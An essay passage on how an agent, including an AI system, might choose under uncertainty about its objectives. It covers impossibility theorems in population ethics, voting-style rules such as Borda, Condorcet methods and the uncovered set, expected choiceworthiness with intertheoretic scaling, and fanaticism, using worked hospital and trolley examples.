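A high threshold prevents circles but does not guarantee a partial ordering. Suppose Z(a, b) and Z(b, c) are both 0.8 and Z(a, c) is 0.6, which is coherent. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent accepts that a is better than b and that b is better than c, but not that a is better than c. Dietrich and List show that an agent that judges each comparison only by that comparison's probability must require certainty to guarantee transitivity. The accepted comparisons then form the familiar partial ordering, which keeps only unanimous comparisons.

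Their main theorem has the same source as Arrow's theorem about voting. If we replace the voters with an agent's possible orderings, and the share of voters with probability, both theorems follow from a more general one. Outside some limiting cases, no rule for turning probabilities into beliefs can do all of the following:

- work for every coherent set of probabilities
- produce beliefs that are consistent and leave no question open
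- judge each statement by its own probability alone
- keep the agent's beliefs unchanged when it is already certain about everything.

Dietrich and List think the requirement to leave no question open is the most natural one to relax, followed by the requirement to judge each statement separately. One rule that relaxes the second requirement goes through statements in a fixed order of priority. It accepts any statement that follows from those already accepted, and applies a threshold to the others.

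With the four equally likely orderings and a threshold of 0.7, this rule accepts the first three links it considers. It must then accept the reverse of the fourth, which has a probability of only 0.25. The order of priority therefore determines which condition is violated. Another of their rules picks the ordering closest overall to the probabilities, but here all four orderings are equally close.

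An agent could also settle for avoiding only short circles. Any threshold above 0.75 rules out circles of four or fewer outcomes but may allow longer ones. Dietrich and List regard a contradiction that requires many beliefs as less "blatant" than one between two or three.

### Ninety-nine per cent sure of every link

The theorem forces very little doubt about any single link in a long circle. With 100 links, an agent can be 99 per cent sure of each one. The same situation arises in two older philosophical puzzles. In the lottery paradox, someone who knows that one of 100 tickets will win can still be 99 per cent sure that any particular ticket will lose. In the preface paradox, an author believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

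*Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?* (Littlejohn, 2024) discusses a version with a visitors' book. Each friend who stays writes an interesting fact, and the last one writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. It may seem rational to believe each entry, although they cannot all be true.

If an author's book contains a mistake, being only 99 per cent sure of each statement does not remove it. In the same way, if one total ordering is correct, at least one of the moral conditions is false, and being less confident in all of them does not make them compatible. Eckersley writes that the paradoxes "can be avoided" by making objectives uncertain, but the agent avoids only being certain of claims that contradict one another.

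The comparison also suggests a use for the theorem. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) concludes that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and that combining individually probable conclusions is unreliable. Long moral arguments combine conclusions in this way. If 100 orderings, each breaking a different link, are again equally likely, the first 10 links all hold with probability 0.9, the first 50 with probability 0.5, and the first 99 with probability 0.01. An agent can therefore be almost certain of each step towards the Repugnant Conclusion and still coherently reject the conclusion.

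### Spreading the doubt or dropping a condition

The simplest alternative is to drop one condition, which gives that condition a violation probability of 1 and the others 0. Spreading the doubt equally over four conditions gives each a violation probability of 0.25. The probabilities add up to 1 in both cases, so the expected number of conditions that the correct ordering violates is the same. Spreading the doubt only reduces the largest violation probability, and it does so by making the agent doubt conditions that it may have had no reason to doubt.

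Someone persuaded by Huemer that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is unreliable has a reason to put most of the doubt on Quality, and spreading it evenly across the conditions would ignore that reason. The theorem gives the smallest possible value for the largest violation probability, but an agent's credences should depend on the evidence for each condition, not on how close they come to this minimum.

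Eckersley also considers giving some conditions more weight than others. Suppose it would be ten times as bad to break Egalitarian Dominance as to break any of the other three. To minimize the largest weighted violation, the agent would set the violation probability of Egalitarian Dominance at about 0.03 and the others at about 0.32 each. This is more plausible than 0.25 for all four, but someone has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about which condition to drop will probably disagree about the weights too.

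Published criticisms or extensions of the theorem are hard to find. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Eckersley's paper for the impossibility theorems of population ethics. In notes on sicpers.info, a reader explains the probabilistic model and adds that the remaining chances of violating a constraint "should at least be free of systematic bias". The theorem does not guarantee even this, because it also allows an agent that is certain to violate Quality and no other constraint.

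The best argument for spreading the doubt across the four conditions comes from logic. In *Probabilistic Entailment on First Order Languages and Reasoning with Inconsistencies*, Rafiee Rad (2022) considers someone who has received conflicting information and has no reason to discard one part rather than another. He treats the conflict as a sign that the information is uncertain, and lowers the probabilities of the statements involved only as much as necessary. On this approach, each of the four conditions would get a probability of 0.75, while a fifth principle compatible with every way of resolving the conflict would keep a probability of 1.

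This approach has an advantage over dropping a condition. Under the usual rule for updating probabilities, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so an agent that is certain Quality is false can never learn otherwise. An agent that gives Quality a probability of 0.75 can still respond to a new argument for or against it. Anyone who inspects its probabilities can also see that the question is unsettled, which partly answers Eckersley's worry about building a contested choice into a machine.

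But keeping an open mind requires only that no condition has a probability of zero. An agent could set the violation probability of Quality at 0.97 and the others at 0.01 each. It would have nearly dropped Quality, though it could still change its mind. Spreading the doubt equally makes sense only if the evidence against each condition is about equally strong, and few people who have studied the four conditions think it is.

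## Choosing when only the rankings are known

One natural way for an agent to choose is to average each option's value over the objectives, weighted by its credence in each. But some objectives only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another, so they provide no numbers to average. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's ethics, which ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense to ask which of these two gaps is bigger.

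One proposal treats the choice as an election. Each objective's ranking of the options is a ballot, weighted in proportion to the agent's credence in that objective. Every method of counting votes then gives a rule for acting under uncertainty.

In the example of the hospital with three treatments, suppose a generic version of the drug costs £10,000, making it the cheapest of the three, and the hospital has these credences.

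| Objective | Credence | Treatments, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 0.40 | surgery, drug, palliative care |
| Less suffering | 0.35 | palliative care, drug, surgery |
| Lower cost | 0.25 | drug, palliative care, surgery |

The hospital has no view about how much an extra year or an extra pound matters, so it uses only how the options rank. The drug is better than surgery with probability 0.60 and better than palliative care with probability 0.65. Palliative care is better than surgery with probability 0.60.

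### Looking for the option most likely to be best

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the most probable objective and ignore the rest. In this example, it selects surgery. MacAskill and colleagues quote Edward Gracely, who argued that we can do no better because weighing an act's importance across rival theories is "ultimately meaningless and fruitless".

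One of their objections is that this rule depends on how we count theories. Suppose the hospital distinguishes two versions of "longer life", one that counts all years and one that counts only years of consciousness. Both rank the treatments the same way, and each gets a credence of 0.20. "Less suffering" is now the most probable objective, so the hospital switches to palliative care, although it is exactly as unsure about the treatments as before.

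Choosing the option that is most likely to be best avoids this problem, because it adds up the credences of all objectives that rank the same option first. Surgery is best with probability 0.40, palliative care with 0.35 and the drug with 0.25, so this rule also selects surgery. But the rule ignores how the objectives rank options below first place. Surgery is the worst treatment with probability 0.60, while the drug is certain not to be the worst.

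MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules because of a similar case. A judge can convict an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, call a retrial or acquit him. She gives 35 per cent credence to a view that ranks convicting first and acquitting last, 34 per cent to one that ranks the retrial first, and 31 per cent to one that ranks acquitting first and the retrial second. Convicting is slightly more likely than the retrial to be best, but the retrial is certain to be at least second best. MacAskill and colleagues find it highly plausible that this certainty matters more.

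Eckersley suggests the more cautious rule of taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Surgery leads palliative care by only 0.05, so with a required margin of 0.10 the hospital would ask. We could also read the rule as requiring that margin against each alternative in a pairwise comparison. The drug beats surgery by 0.60 to 0.40 and palliative care by 0.65 to 0.35, so it would pass and the hospital wouldn't need to ask.

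A required margin can also lead to pointless questions. If two equally good surgeons are available, neither operation can be ahead of the other, so on either reading the hospital might have to ask about a choice that makes no difference.

Eckersley's other suggestion is to draw at random from the actions that are "sufficiently likely to be best", with more weight on the likelier ones. He argues that the agent's mistakes would then at least not systematically favour some objectives over others. That depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.30, the hospital picks surgery 53 per cent of the time and palliative care 47 per cent. It never picks the drug, which is the best treatment under lower cost, and the treatment it picks has a 51 per cent chance of being the worst. A cut-off of 0.25 includes the drug but still leaves a 38 per cent chance of picking the worst treatment.

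Eckersley presents these rules as ways to use his uncertain ordering, but pairwise probabilities do not determine how likely an option is to be best. For example, the following credences give the same three pairwise probabilities as the hospital's.

| Treatments, best first | Credence |
|---|---|
| drug, surgery, palliative care | 0.35 |
| palliative care, surgery, drug | 0.35 |
| drug, palliative care, surgery | 0.25 |
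| surgery, drug, palliative care | 0.05 |

Here the drug is best with probability 0.60 and surgery with probability 0.05. An agent that stores only pairwise probabilities therefore cannot apply these rules, except for the pairwise version of the margin.

### Rules that use pairwise probabilities

The Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Weighted by credence, the hospital's scores are:

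- drug: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25
- palliative care: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95
- surgery: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.80

The drug wins. We can also score an option by adding up the probabilities that it is better than each rival. The drug's score is 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar score as the probability that people prefer an option to a randomly drawn alternative.

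With three options, second place is by convention worth half as much as first. The exact value makes little difference in the hospital's case, because the drug wins whenever second place is worth more than a fifth as much as first.

Condorcet thought that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each rival. Here, that means the option is more likely than not to be better than each rival, taken one at a time, so the drug wins again. A Condorcet method is any rule that always selects such an option when one exists. These methods differ in what they do when the majorities form a cycle.

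MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager who has to choose between hiring a single mother, a well-qualified graduate and a young man from a poor background. He has a credence of 0.3 in the order mother, graduate, young man, 0.3 in graduate, young man, mother, and 0.4 in young man, mother, graduate. The mother is then better than the graduate with probability 0.7, the graduate better than the young man with probability 0.6, and the young man better than the mother with probability 0.7.

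The Simpson–Kramer method selects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. The young man loses to the graduate by 0.4 to 0.6, while each of the others loses a comparison by 0.3 to 0.7, so he gets the job. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), Condorcet's proposal for three candidates was unambiguous and gives the same result as many modern methods. The Borda count also selects the young man, with 1.1 points to the mother's 1.0 and the graduate's 0.9.

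A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen, so that the option drawn is at least as likely to be better than any given alternative as to be worse. If one option beats all the others, as the drug does, it gets all the probability. The manager's lottery gives the mother a chance of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. When three options beat one another in a circle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. The mother's chance is the smallest because the graduate beats the young man by only 0.2.

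Halpern and colleagues see an advantage in the lottery because it records a disagreement that a single choice would hide. But players in a game usually randomise because an opponent could exploit a predictable move, and the manager has no opponent. MacAskill and colleagues think he should obviously hire the young man, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the one that puts the young man first has the most credence.

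| Rule | The hospital's choice | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | surgery | credence in each objective |
| Most likely to be best | surgery | probability of each option being best |
| Act if ahead by 0.10, otherwise ask | asks | probability of each option being best |
| Random choice, cut-off 0.30 | surgery (53%) or palliative care (47%) | probability of each option being best |
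| Borda | drug | pairwise probabilities |
| Simpson–Kramer | drug | pairwise probabilities |
| Maximal lottery | drug | pairwise probabilities |

Some Condorcet methods need more than pairwise probabilities. Dodgson's rule, for example, counts how many swaps within the voters' rankings an option would need to beat every rival, so it requires the whole distribution over rankings.

When the two options in every pair are equally likely to be the better one, rules that use only pairwise probabilities also cannot distinguish a compromise that is sure to rank in the middle from an option that is either the best or the worst. MacAskill and colleagues accept this and endorse a condition called Cancellation, under which all options are then equally appropriate. They regard preferring the compromise as a kind of risk aversion, and see no more reason for it here than when the sizes of the differences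 between options are known.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has to give up something. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, but more than one. No rule for turning the voters' rankings into a single ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a total ordering for every possible combination of the voters' total orderings.
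- **Pareto.** If every voter ranks a above b, the rule ranks a above b.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The rule's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a and b.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter such that, whenever she ranks one option above another, the rule does so too, whatever the other voters' rankings are.

Arrow's conditions don't require all votes to count equally, so his theorem holds for objectives with any fixed credences. But some of these conditions are more reasonable than others when applied to objectives.

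The Pareto condition is at least as convincing for objectives as it is for people. If every objective that the hospital takes seriously ranks one treatment above another, the hospital is certain that the higher-ranked treatment is better.

Unrestricted domain needs a different defence for objectives than for people, because a person might have any ranking, whereas the content of an objective is fixed. The defence is that the options change from one decision to the next, so an agent needs a rule that works for whatever combination of rankings comes up. The theorem may still not cause a problem in a particular case. For example, none of the hospital's objectives ranks the drug last, and when one of three options is never ranked last, majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

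The ban on dictators is harder to justify. It protects voters from the unfairness of always being overruled, but an agent who overrules an objective wrongs nobody. With fixed credences, My Favourite Theory breaks only this condition, so anyone who accepts a dictator can satisfy all the other conditions. The objection to the rule has to be that it wastes information, since in the hospital's case it follows an objective with a credence of 0.40 and disregards the objectives that share the remaining 0.60.

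The Borda rule violates independence. Suppose a different hospital has a credence of 0.6 in the order surgery, drug, palliative care, and 0.4 in the order drug, palliative care, surgery. The drug scores 1.4 and surgery 1.2. If the second order changes to drug, surgery, palliative care, surgery wins by 1.6 to 1.4, although both objectives rank surgery and the drug relative to each other as before. With the original orders, surgery also wins if palliative care becomes unavailable, even though both objectives rank palliative care below the drug.

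A defender of Borda can reply that the third option is evidence of how much better one of the other two is. In the second order, palliative care comes between the drug and surgery, which might suggest that the drug is much better than surgery. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) describes the Borda school as inferring strength of preference from rank in this way. But the evidence is poor, because the list of available treatments may be an accident, and losing palliative care does not reduce the drug's advantage over surgery.

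MacAskill and colleagues consider scoring each option against every conceivable option instead of only the available ones. An option's score would then not depend on which others were available, but nobody could calculate it. They tentatively keep to the available options and accept that removing a losing option can change the winner. Nehring thinks the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is that some dependence on context is unavoidable.

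Eckersley remarks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. He says it results from our inability to compare different people's preferences and from the need for a voting system that gives people no reason to lie, and that AI systems may not face these constraints. However, honest voting is not one of Arrow's conditions. His theorem takes the rankings as given, and a separate result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, deals with lying. MacAskill and colleagues point out that an objective cannot misreport its ranking. This removes one practical reason for wanting independence, but Arrow's theorem still holds.

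Eckersley is right that comparability matters. If every objective scored the options on a common scale, an agent could average the scores, and its ranking of two options would depend only on the scores of those two. But an AI system that knows only how Kant's ethics ranks three acts is in the same position as a person who knows only that ranking, so the difficulty is not specific to machines. Scores without a common scale would not remove it, since Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains if we cannot compare one voter's units with another's.

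### The dispute over Borda

MacAskill and colleagues choose Borda over Condorcet methods mainly because Condorcet methods violate a condition they call Updating Consistency, which requires that gaining credence in a view never make the agent's choice worse by that view's standards. In their counterexample, a military commander can get aid to a distant town in four ways, here called w, x, y and z. She then hears a good argument for the last view in the table.

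| Options, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| z, w, x, y | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| z, w, y, x | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| x, y, z, w | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| y, z, x, w | 1/16 | 5/20 |

At first, the Simpson–Kramer method selects z, because z's heaviest defeat is 6 to 10, against y, while every other option has a defeat of 5 to 11 or worse. After the argument, z loses to y by 6 to 14, and x now has the smallest heaviest defeat, at 9 to 11. The commander therefore switches from z to x, although z ranks above x on the view she has just become more confident in. Under Borda she would switch from w to z, which ranks higher than w on that view.

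Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method for picking a single option, not just the Simpson–Kramer method, has this problem in some cases with four or more options.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, accepts the analogy with voting but makes two objections to Borda. One is that it treats rankings as if they contained quantities, because each step down a ranking lowers an option's score by the same amount. MacAskill and colleagues could answer that the points only count votes and are not meant to measure how good anything is. We can even calculate the scores from pairwise probabilities without mentioning steps. Tarsney's other objection is about the list of rivals, on which the scores still depend.

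An example from Graham Oddie, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, shows the difficulty. A runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that it kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of it. She has three views:

- 0.4 credence that flicking is best, then pushing, then doing nothing
- 0.3 credence that doing nothing is best and the other two are equally bad
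- 0.3 credence that doing nothing is best, then flicking, then pushing.

To allow for ties, MacAskill and colleagues also subtract a point for every option ranked higher. Flicking the switch then scores 0.5, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing the man −0.9. If the switch can be flicked to the left or to the right, with the same effect, there are four options. Doing nothing now scores 0.6 and each way of flicking scores 0.5, so under this method Sophie should let the five people die, only because flicking the switch has been counted as two options.

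MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. If the three original options each have a size of one third, then flicking left and flicking right have one sixth each, and flicking wins however finely we divide it. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes would keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports him, because flicking beats doing nothing only if pushing the man has more than two sevenths of the total size. Sophie should flick if pushing has one third, but do nothing if it has one quarter. None of her views ranks pushing above flicking, so it is hard to see why the size of pushing should decide whether she saves the five.

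A simpler repair is to count two options as one whenever every objective ranks them as equal. This prevents the switch, but not when the two options differ slightly. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for a similar problem in reward models, where many near-identical answers to a question can distort the scores. The remedy gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

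The hospital with the generic drug does not have this problem. The drug beats both rivals, so it would stay in the lead no matter how many copies of any treatment were added.

Tarsney's alternative to Borda is the uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other option, where a win is better than a tie and a tie is better than a loss. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) distinguishes three main definitions, which agree when there are no ties. Tarsney uses Richard McKelvey's.

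In the hospital's case, the drug covers both other treatments and is the only permitted choice. Copies of an option make no difference, since each copy has the same wins and losses as the original. Doing nothing is Sophie's only permitted choice whether or not the switch can move in two directions, because her credence that doing nothing is best is 0.6.

Tarsney argues that the uncovered set also mostly escapes the objection to Condorcet methods. The commander's case supports this. At first she may choose w, x or z, because x covers y. After the argument she may choose w, y or z, because w covers x. The new evidence has replaced x with y, the favourite option of the view that the evidence supports.

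The uncovered set depends only on which option wins each comparison, not by how much. Suppose a hospital ranks three treatments from best to worst, with a credence of 0.49 in surgery, drug, palliative care; 0.49 in drug, palliative care, surgery; and 0.02 in palliative care, surgery, drug. Surgery beats the drug by 0.51 to 0.49, palliative care beats surgery by the same margin, and the drug beats palliative care by 0.98 to 0.02. These results form a cycle, so no treatment covers another and the hospital may choose any of them, including palliative care, even though it is 98 per cent sure that the drug is better.

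Borda avoids this result and selects the drug. But in the earlier case, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it selected the drug even though surgery was more likely than not to be better than each alternative. It is hard to see what could outweigh that likelihood for an agent who knows only rankings. The Simpson–Kramer method does well in both cases, selecting surgery in the earlier one and ruling out palliative care in the later one. But in the commander's case, it selected a worse option after a good argument.

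## Choosing when objectives also say how much better

Rules that use only rankings treat a tiny difference between two options the same as a huge one. If each objective also gives every option a value on an interval scale, an agent can take the sizes of the differences into account. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, so this average is the option's expected choiceworthiness:

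EC(a) = the sum, over all objectives, of credence × the value the objective gives to a

In the hospital example with the generic drug, suppose the credences and rankings stay the same but each objective now also has values.

| Objective | Credence | Surgery | Drug | Palliative care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 0.40 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Less suffering | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Lower cost | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

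The drug's expected choiceworthiness is 0.40 × 9 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.45. Surgery scores 4.00 and palliative care scores 36.25, so palliative care has the highest score, although the drug won every pairwise comparison when the hospital had only rankings.

### The analogy with doubt about facts

The main argument for this rule is that people already average over possibilities when they are unsure about facts. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets. Without further reason, moral uncertainty should not need its own theory either.

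The rule also accounts for how much is at stake. Drivers wear seat belts even though they probably won't crash, because a crash would be so much worse than the slight discomfort of a belt. Similarly, someone who thinks that eating meat is probably acceptable, but possibly a grave wrong, has a reason to give up a slightly tastier meal. With Susan's vial, giving all the medicine to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while splitting it has 73.5. Under the rule, Susan should split it, even though she is certain that splitting is not the best option.

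Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject the analogy and hold that a person should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever she believes. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this "singularly unhelpful" to anyone who doesn't know which theory is true. The analogy's support is also conditional. Makins says that if maximising expected value is right for doubt about facts, then it is right for doubt about morality. A critic who thinks people may reasonably be more cautious about facts than maximising expected value allows can say the same about morality.

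### Units that nobody has fixed

Palliative care wins in the example because "less suffering" has values up to 100. If we divide all of that objective's values by 100, the drug scores 6.10, surgery 4.00 and palliative care 1.60. An interval scale allows this change because the division preserves the ratios between differences. Both sets of numbers therefore represent the objective equally well, but they lead to different choices of treatment.

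Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at welfare 50 with one of 16 people at welfare 25. An agent divides its credence equally between the total and the average view. The larger population is ahead by 200 on total welfare and behind by 25 on average welfare, so it has the higher expected value. Multiplying the average view's values by a million gives the smaller population the higher expected value.

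Adding a constant to all of an objective's values doesn't change how the options rank, because every option's score rises by the same amount. An agent therefore needs to compare the objectives' units but not their zero points.

Makins distinguishes two reasons for thinking that no such comparison is possible. One is that nothing fixes the scale, even when two theories agree about what matters. The other is that theories may measure different things. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Carr 2021) illustrates this with one theory that values only happiness and another that values only the cultivation of virtue. Neither includes an exchange rate between the two. If happiness and virtue are incomparable, averaging them makes no more sense than averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

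### Proposed common scales

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Applied to objectives, this means rescaling each one's values to run from 0 to 1. When objectives have interval scales but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues instead favour giving each the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their mean. They argue that this gives each objective equal influence on the choice.

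| Scale | Surgery | Drug | Palliative care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 4.00 | 6.45 | 36.25 |
| Equal range, 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Equal variance | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.05 |

Both rescalings select the drug, but they can disagree in other cases. For example, one objective might forbid one of 100 options and treat the other 99 as equally good, while a second divides the same options into 50 good and 50 bad. With equal ranges, the gap between good and bad is the same size on both objectives. With equal variances, it is about five times as large on the first. In a choice between the forbidden option, which the second objective rates good, and an option it rates bad, the first objective prevails if its credence is above 0.5 with equal ranges, but above only about 0.17 with equal variances. Equal variance therefore assumes that an objective that rarely distinguishes between options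 should count for more when it does.

Both methods also assume that every objective has the same amount at stake, which is often false in a given decision. Suppose two treatments cost the same, but one gives an extra day of life and the other spares the patient a month of agony. If the hospital rescales its objectives using only these two options, the day and the month count equally. It then chooses the extra day, because its credence in longer life is 0.40 and its credence in less suffering is 0.35.

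Rescaling for each decision also lets a losing option change the winner. Suppose a clinic abroad offers a fourth treatment worth 5 for longer life, 50 for less suffering and −90 for lower cost. When every objective is rescaled to the same range, this treatment comes last with 0.38. But it widens the range of costs, so rescaling shrinks the cost differences between the other three treatments. Surgery now scores 0.625 and the drug 0.614, so the hospital switches to surgery.

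An agent could avoid both problems by fixing the scale once, over all possible options. But many objectives have no best or worst possible option, so their values cannot be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Using the variance over all possible options requires deciding how much each option counts. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar decision when they give options sizes for counting votes.

Other proposals compare theories using something they agree on. In an example from Greaves and Ord, one view counts everyone's welfare and another counts only the welfare of people who already exist. Both seem to give the same value to making an existing person happier, so this value can serve as the common unit. On that scale, far more is at stake in decisions about future generations under the first view than under the second. Giving the two views equal ranges or variances would reduce this difference.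 The method works well for theories that differ in whose welfare counts, but it can't be used for Carr's theories of happiness and virtue, which have no value in common.

A bolder proposal is that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, independent of any theory. Carr reports that William MacAskill compares it to electric charge. The coulomb is an arbitrary unit, but one object really can have more charge than another. A defender of this view still has to describe the quantity and give a reason to believe it exists.

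### Objectives with vague values

Averaging also requires every objective to assign values to the options, not just rank them. Carr doubts that a theory that only ranks options could be credible. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that giving $4,999 is only slightly worse than giving $5,000 while bombing a school is far worse. Carr calls this absurd and suggests that most theories that seem only to rank options actually assign them vague values.

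Carr represents a vague theory with a set of scoring functions instead of one. An agent that is unsure between two vague theories then has to decide which functions to combine, and neither theory specifies this. In one example, the theories are equally probable and each has two functions. Under one pairing, option A averages 4.5 on the first pair and 0 on the second, while option B averages 1 and 2, so each option is best on one pair. Under the other pairing, A averages 2.5 and 2 while B averages 1.5 on both pairs, so A is always best.

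Using all the possible pairs avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can fail to preserve real connections between theories. If one theory includes every value that another does and adds happiness, it should assign a happy outcome a higher value than the other theory does, however we make the shared values precise. In some of the pairs, it would assign a lower value.

Carr prefers a solution that doesn't use theories. The agent gives credences directly to claims about the options, such as that an act is acceptable, wrong or monstrous, and defines these levels in relation to one another, so it doesn't have to work out how two theories' scales line up. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, thinks this method can work, but replies that the agent still has to justify the comparisons, because the problem is not specific to theories. In the hospital's case,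 the staff would still need a reason to say that a painful death is ten times as bad as an early one, rather than twice as bad.

### The agent's own desires

Makins proposes measuring how much the agent would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives the option. The agent then averages the strengths of these desires, weighted by its credence in each theory. The strengths are in the same units because all the desires belong to one agent.

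This method also works for moral views that don't assign numbers to actions. For example, the Ten Commandments forbid lying but don't measure how bad a lie is. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings terribly can still imagine that the commandment is correct and consider how much she would then want to avoid lying.

The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused. In his view, a supposition is a standpoint from which someone evaluates options, not part of what she evaluates. Makins answers that we compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, we can sensibly ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

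Another worry is that the proposal changes the question. The original rule is for someone who wants only to do what is right, whereas Makins allows a person to care little about morality even if a demanding theory is true. He accepts this because he is asking how people can best achieve their own ends, and he adds that such a person may still deserve moral criticism. But someone who wants to know how much weight a theory deserves learns only how much she already gives it. When a hospital is choosing, it is also unclear whose desires should count.

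### Small credences and huge stakes

Even with a common scale, an objective that is almost certainly wrong can determine the choice if it gives one option an enormous advantage. Many philosophers call this fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues use "swamping" for finite stakes and keep "fanaticism" for infinite ones.

In Makins's example, a lottery winner chooses between giving to a malaria charity and giving to her family. On an impartial theory, giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to her family is worth 10. On a theory with special duties to relatives, the values are 40 and 60. If her credence is 0.4 in the first theory and 0.6 in the second, giving to the charity has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for giving to her family. The charity's expected value would still be higher, at 59.2 compared with 59.0, if she were 98 per cent sure of the second theory.

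If only one theory assigns an option infinite value, positive or negative, any credence above zero in that theory makes the option's expected choiceworthiness infinite. If an option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that doubts about facts raise the same problem, because a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can also dominate an ordinary expected value calculation. A solution for doubts about facts may therefore also work for doubts about objectives. This makes fanaticism a weaker objection to the analogy between the two, but the reply does not help the lottery winner.

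Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 prevents fanaticism, because an objective with a credence of 0.02 can then shift the comparison between two options by at most 0.02. But it also removes much of the sensitivity to stakes that made averaging attractive. Under Makins's proposal, fanaticism affects only agents whose desires would be extreme on the supposition that an extreme theory was true. Fanaticism would return if believing a moral theory necessarily gave people an overriding desire to follow it, but Makins thinks anyone who accepts this view of moral belief has little reason to object to fanaticism.

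### Averaging over theories of population

Greaves and Ord show that something like fanaticism occurs systematically in population ethics. As the number of lives at stake grows, expected value comes to favour the option that the total view prefers, even if the agent gives that view a very low credence and most of its other theories disagree. They study three choices:

- adding one person to the population
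- helping people who already exist at the cost of a higher risk of early human extinction
- making people on Earth worse off to pay for settlements on other planets.

Total welfare can grow without limit as people are added, while average welfare cannot exceed the welfare of the best-off person. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in the average view and 0.01 in the total view, and is comparing a population of 1,000 people at welfare 100 with one of ten million people at welfare 3. Multiplying average welfare by 1,000 puts both views on one scale, because one extra unit of welfare for one of the 1,000 people is then worth 1 on either view.

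| Population | Average view | Total view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 30,000,000 | 302,970 |

The larger population ranks higher overall, even though the agent is 99 per cent sure of a view on which it is far worse than the smaller one. If the agent's credence in the total view were one in ten thousand, the larger population would need about 323 million people to rank higher. A different exchange rate between the views would change these figures, but some number of people would always be enough.

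Being uncertain about its objective may therefore not keep an agent from the Repugnant Conclusion. In the example, Quality, the condition that rules the conclusion out, has a violation probability of only 0.01, but the agent's choices violate it whenever the larger population is big enough. A low violation probability does not mean that an agent's choices will usually respect the condition.

The averaging also gives the agent the same ranking of populations as a formula that Eckersley rejected, total + w × average, here with w = 99,000. The ranking therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion as well as the Repugnant Conclusion.

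Greaves and Ord add that if the agent also has some credence in critical-level views, which subtract a fixed amount for each person, one of these may prevail instead of the total view. For example, equal credences in critical levels of 0 and 10 have the same effect as a single level of 5. No number of people at welfare level 3 would then outrank the original 1,000, but a large enough number at level 6 would.

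Their analysis covers only theories that provide values and rank every pair of populations, so it excludes theories like Broome's, which leave some comparisons open. It also assumes that the theories share a scale that stays the same across decisions. An agent that rescaled both views to run from 0 to 1 for each decision would choose the 1,000 people, by 0.99 to 0.01. Most of the voting rules would give the same answer, but these methods would also ignore the stakes in every other decision.

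Greaves and Ord have "some sympathy" with readers who take the result as a reason to reject expected value, but they still find expected value very plausible. Based on rough calculations, they also think real populations may well be large enough for the effect to occur.

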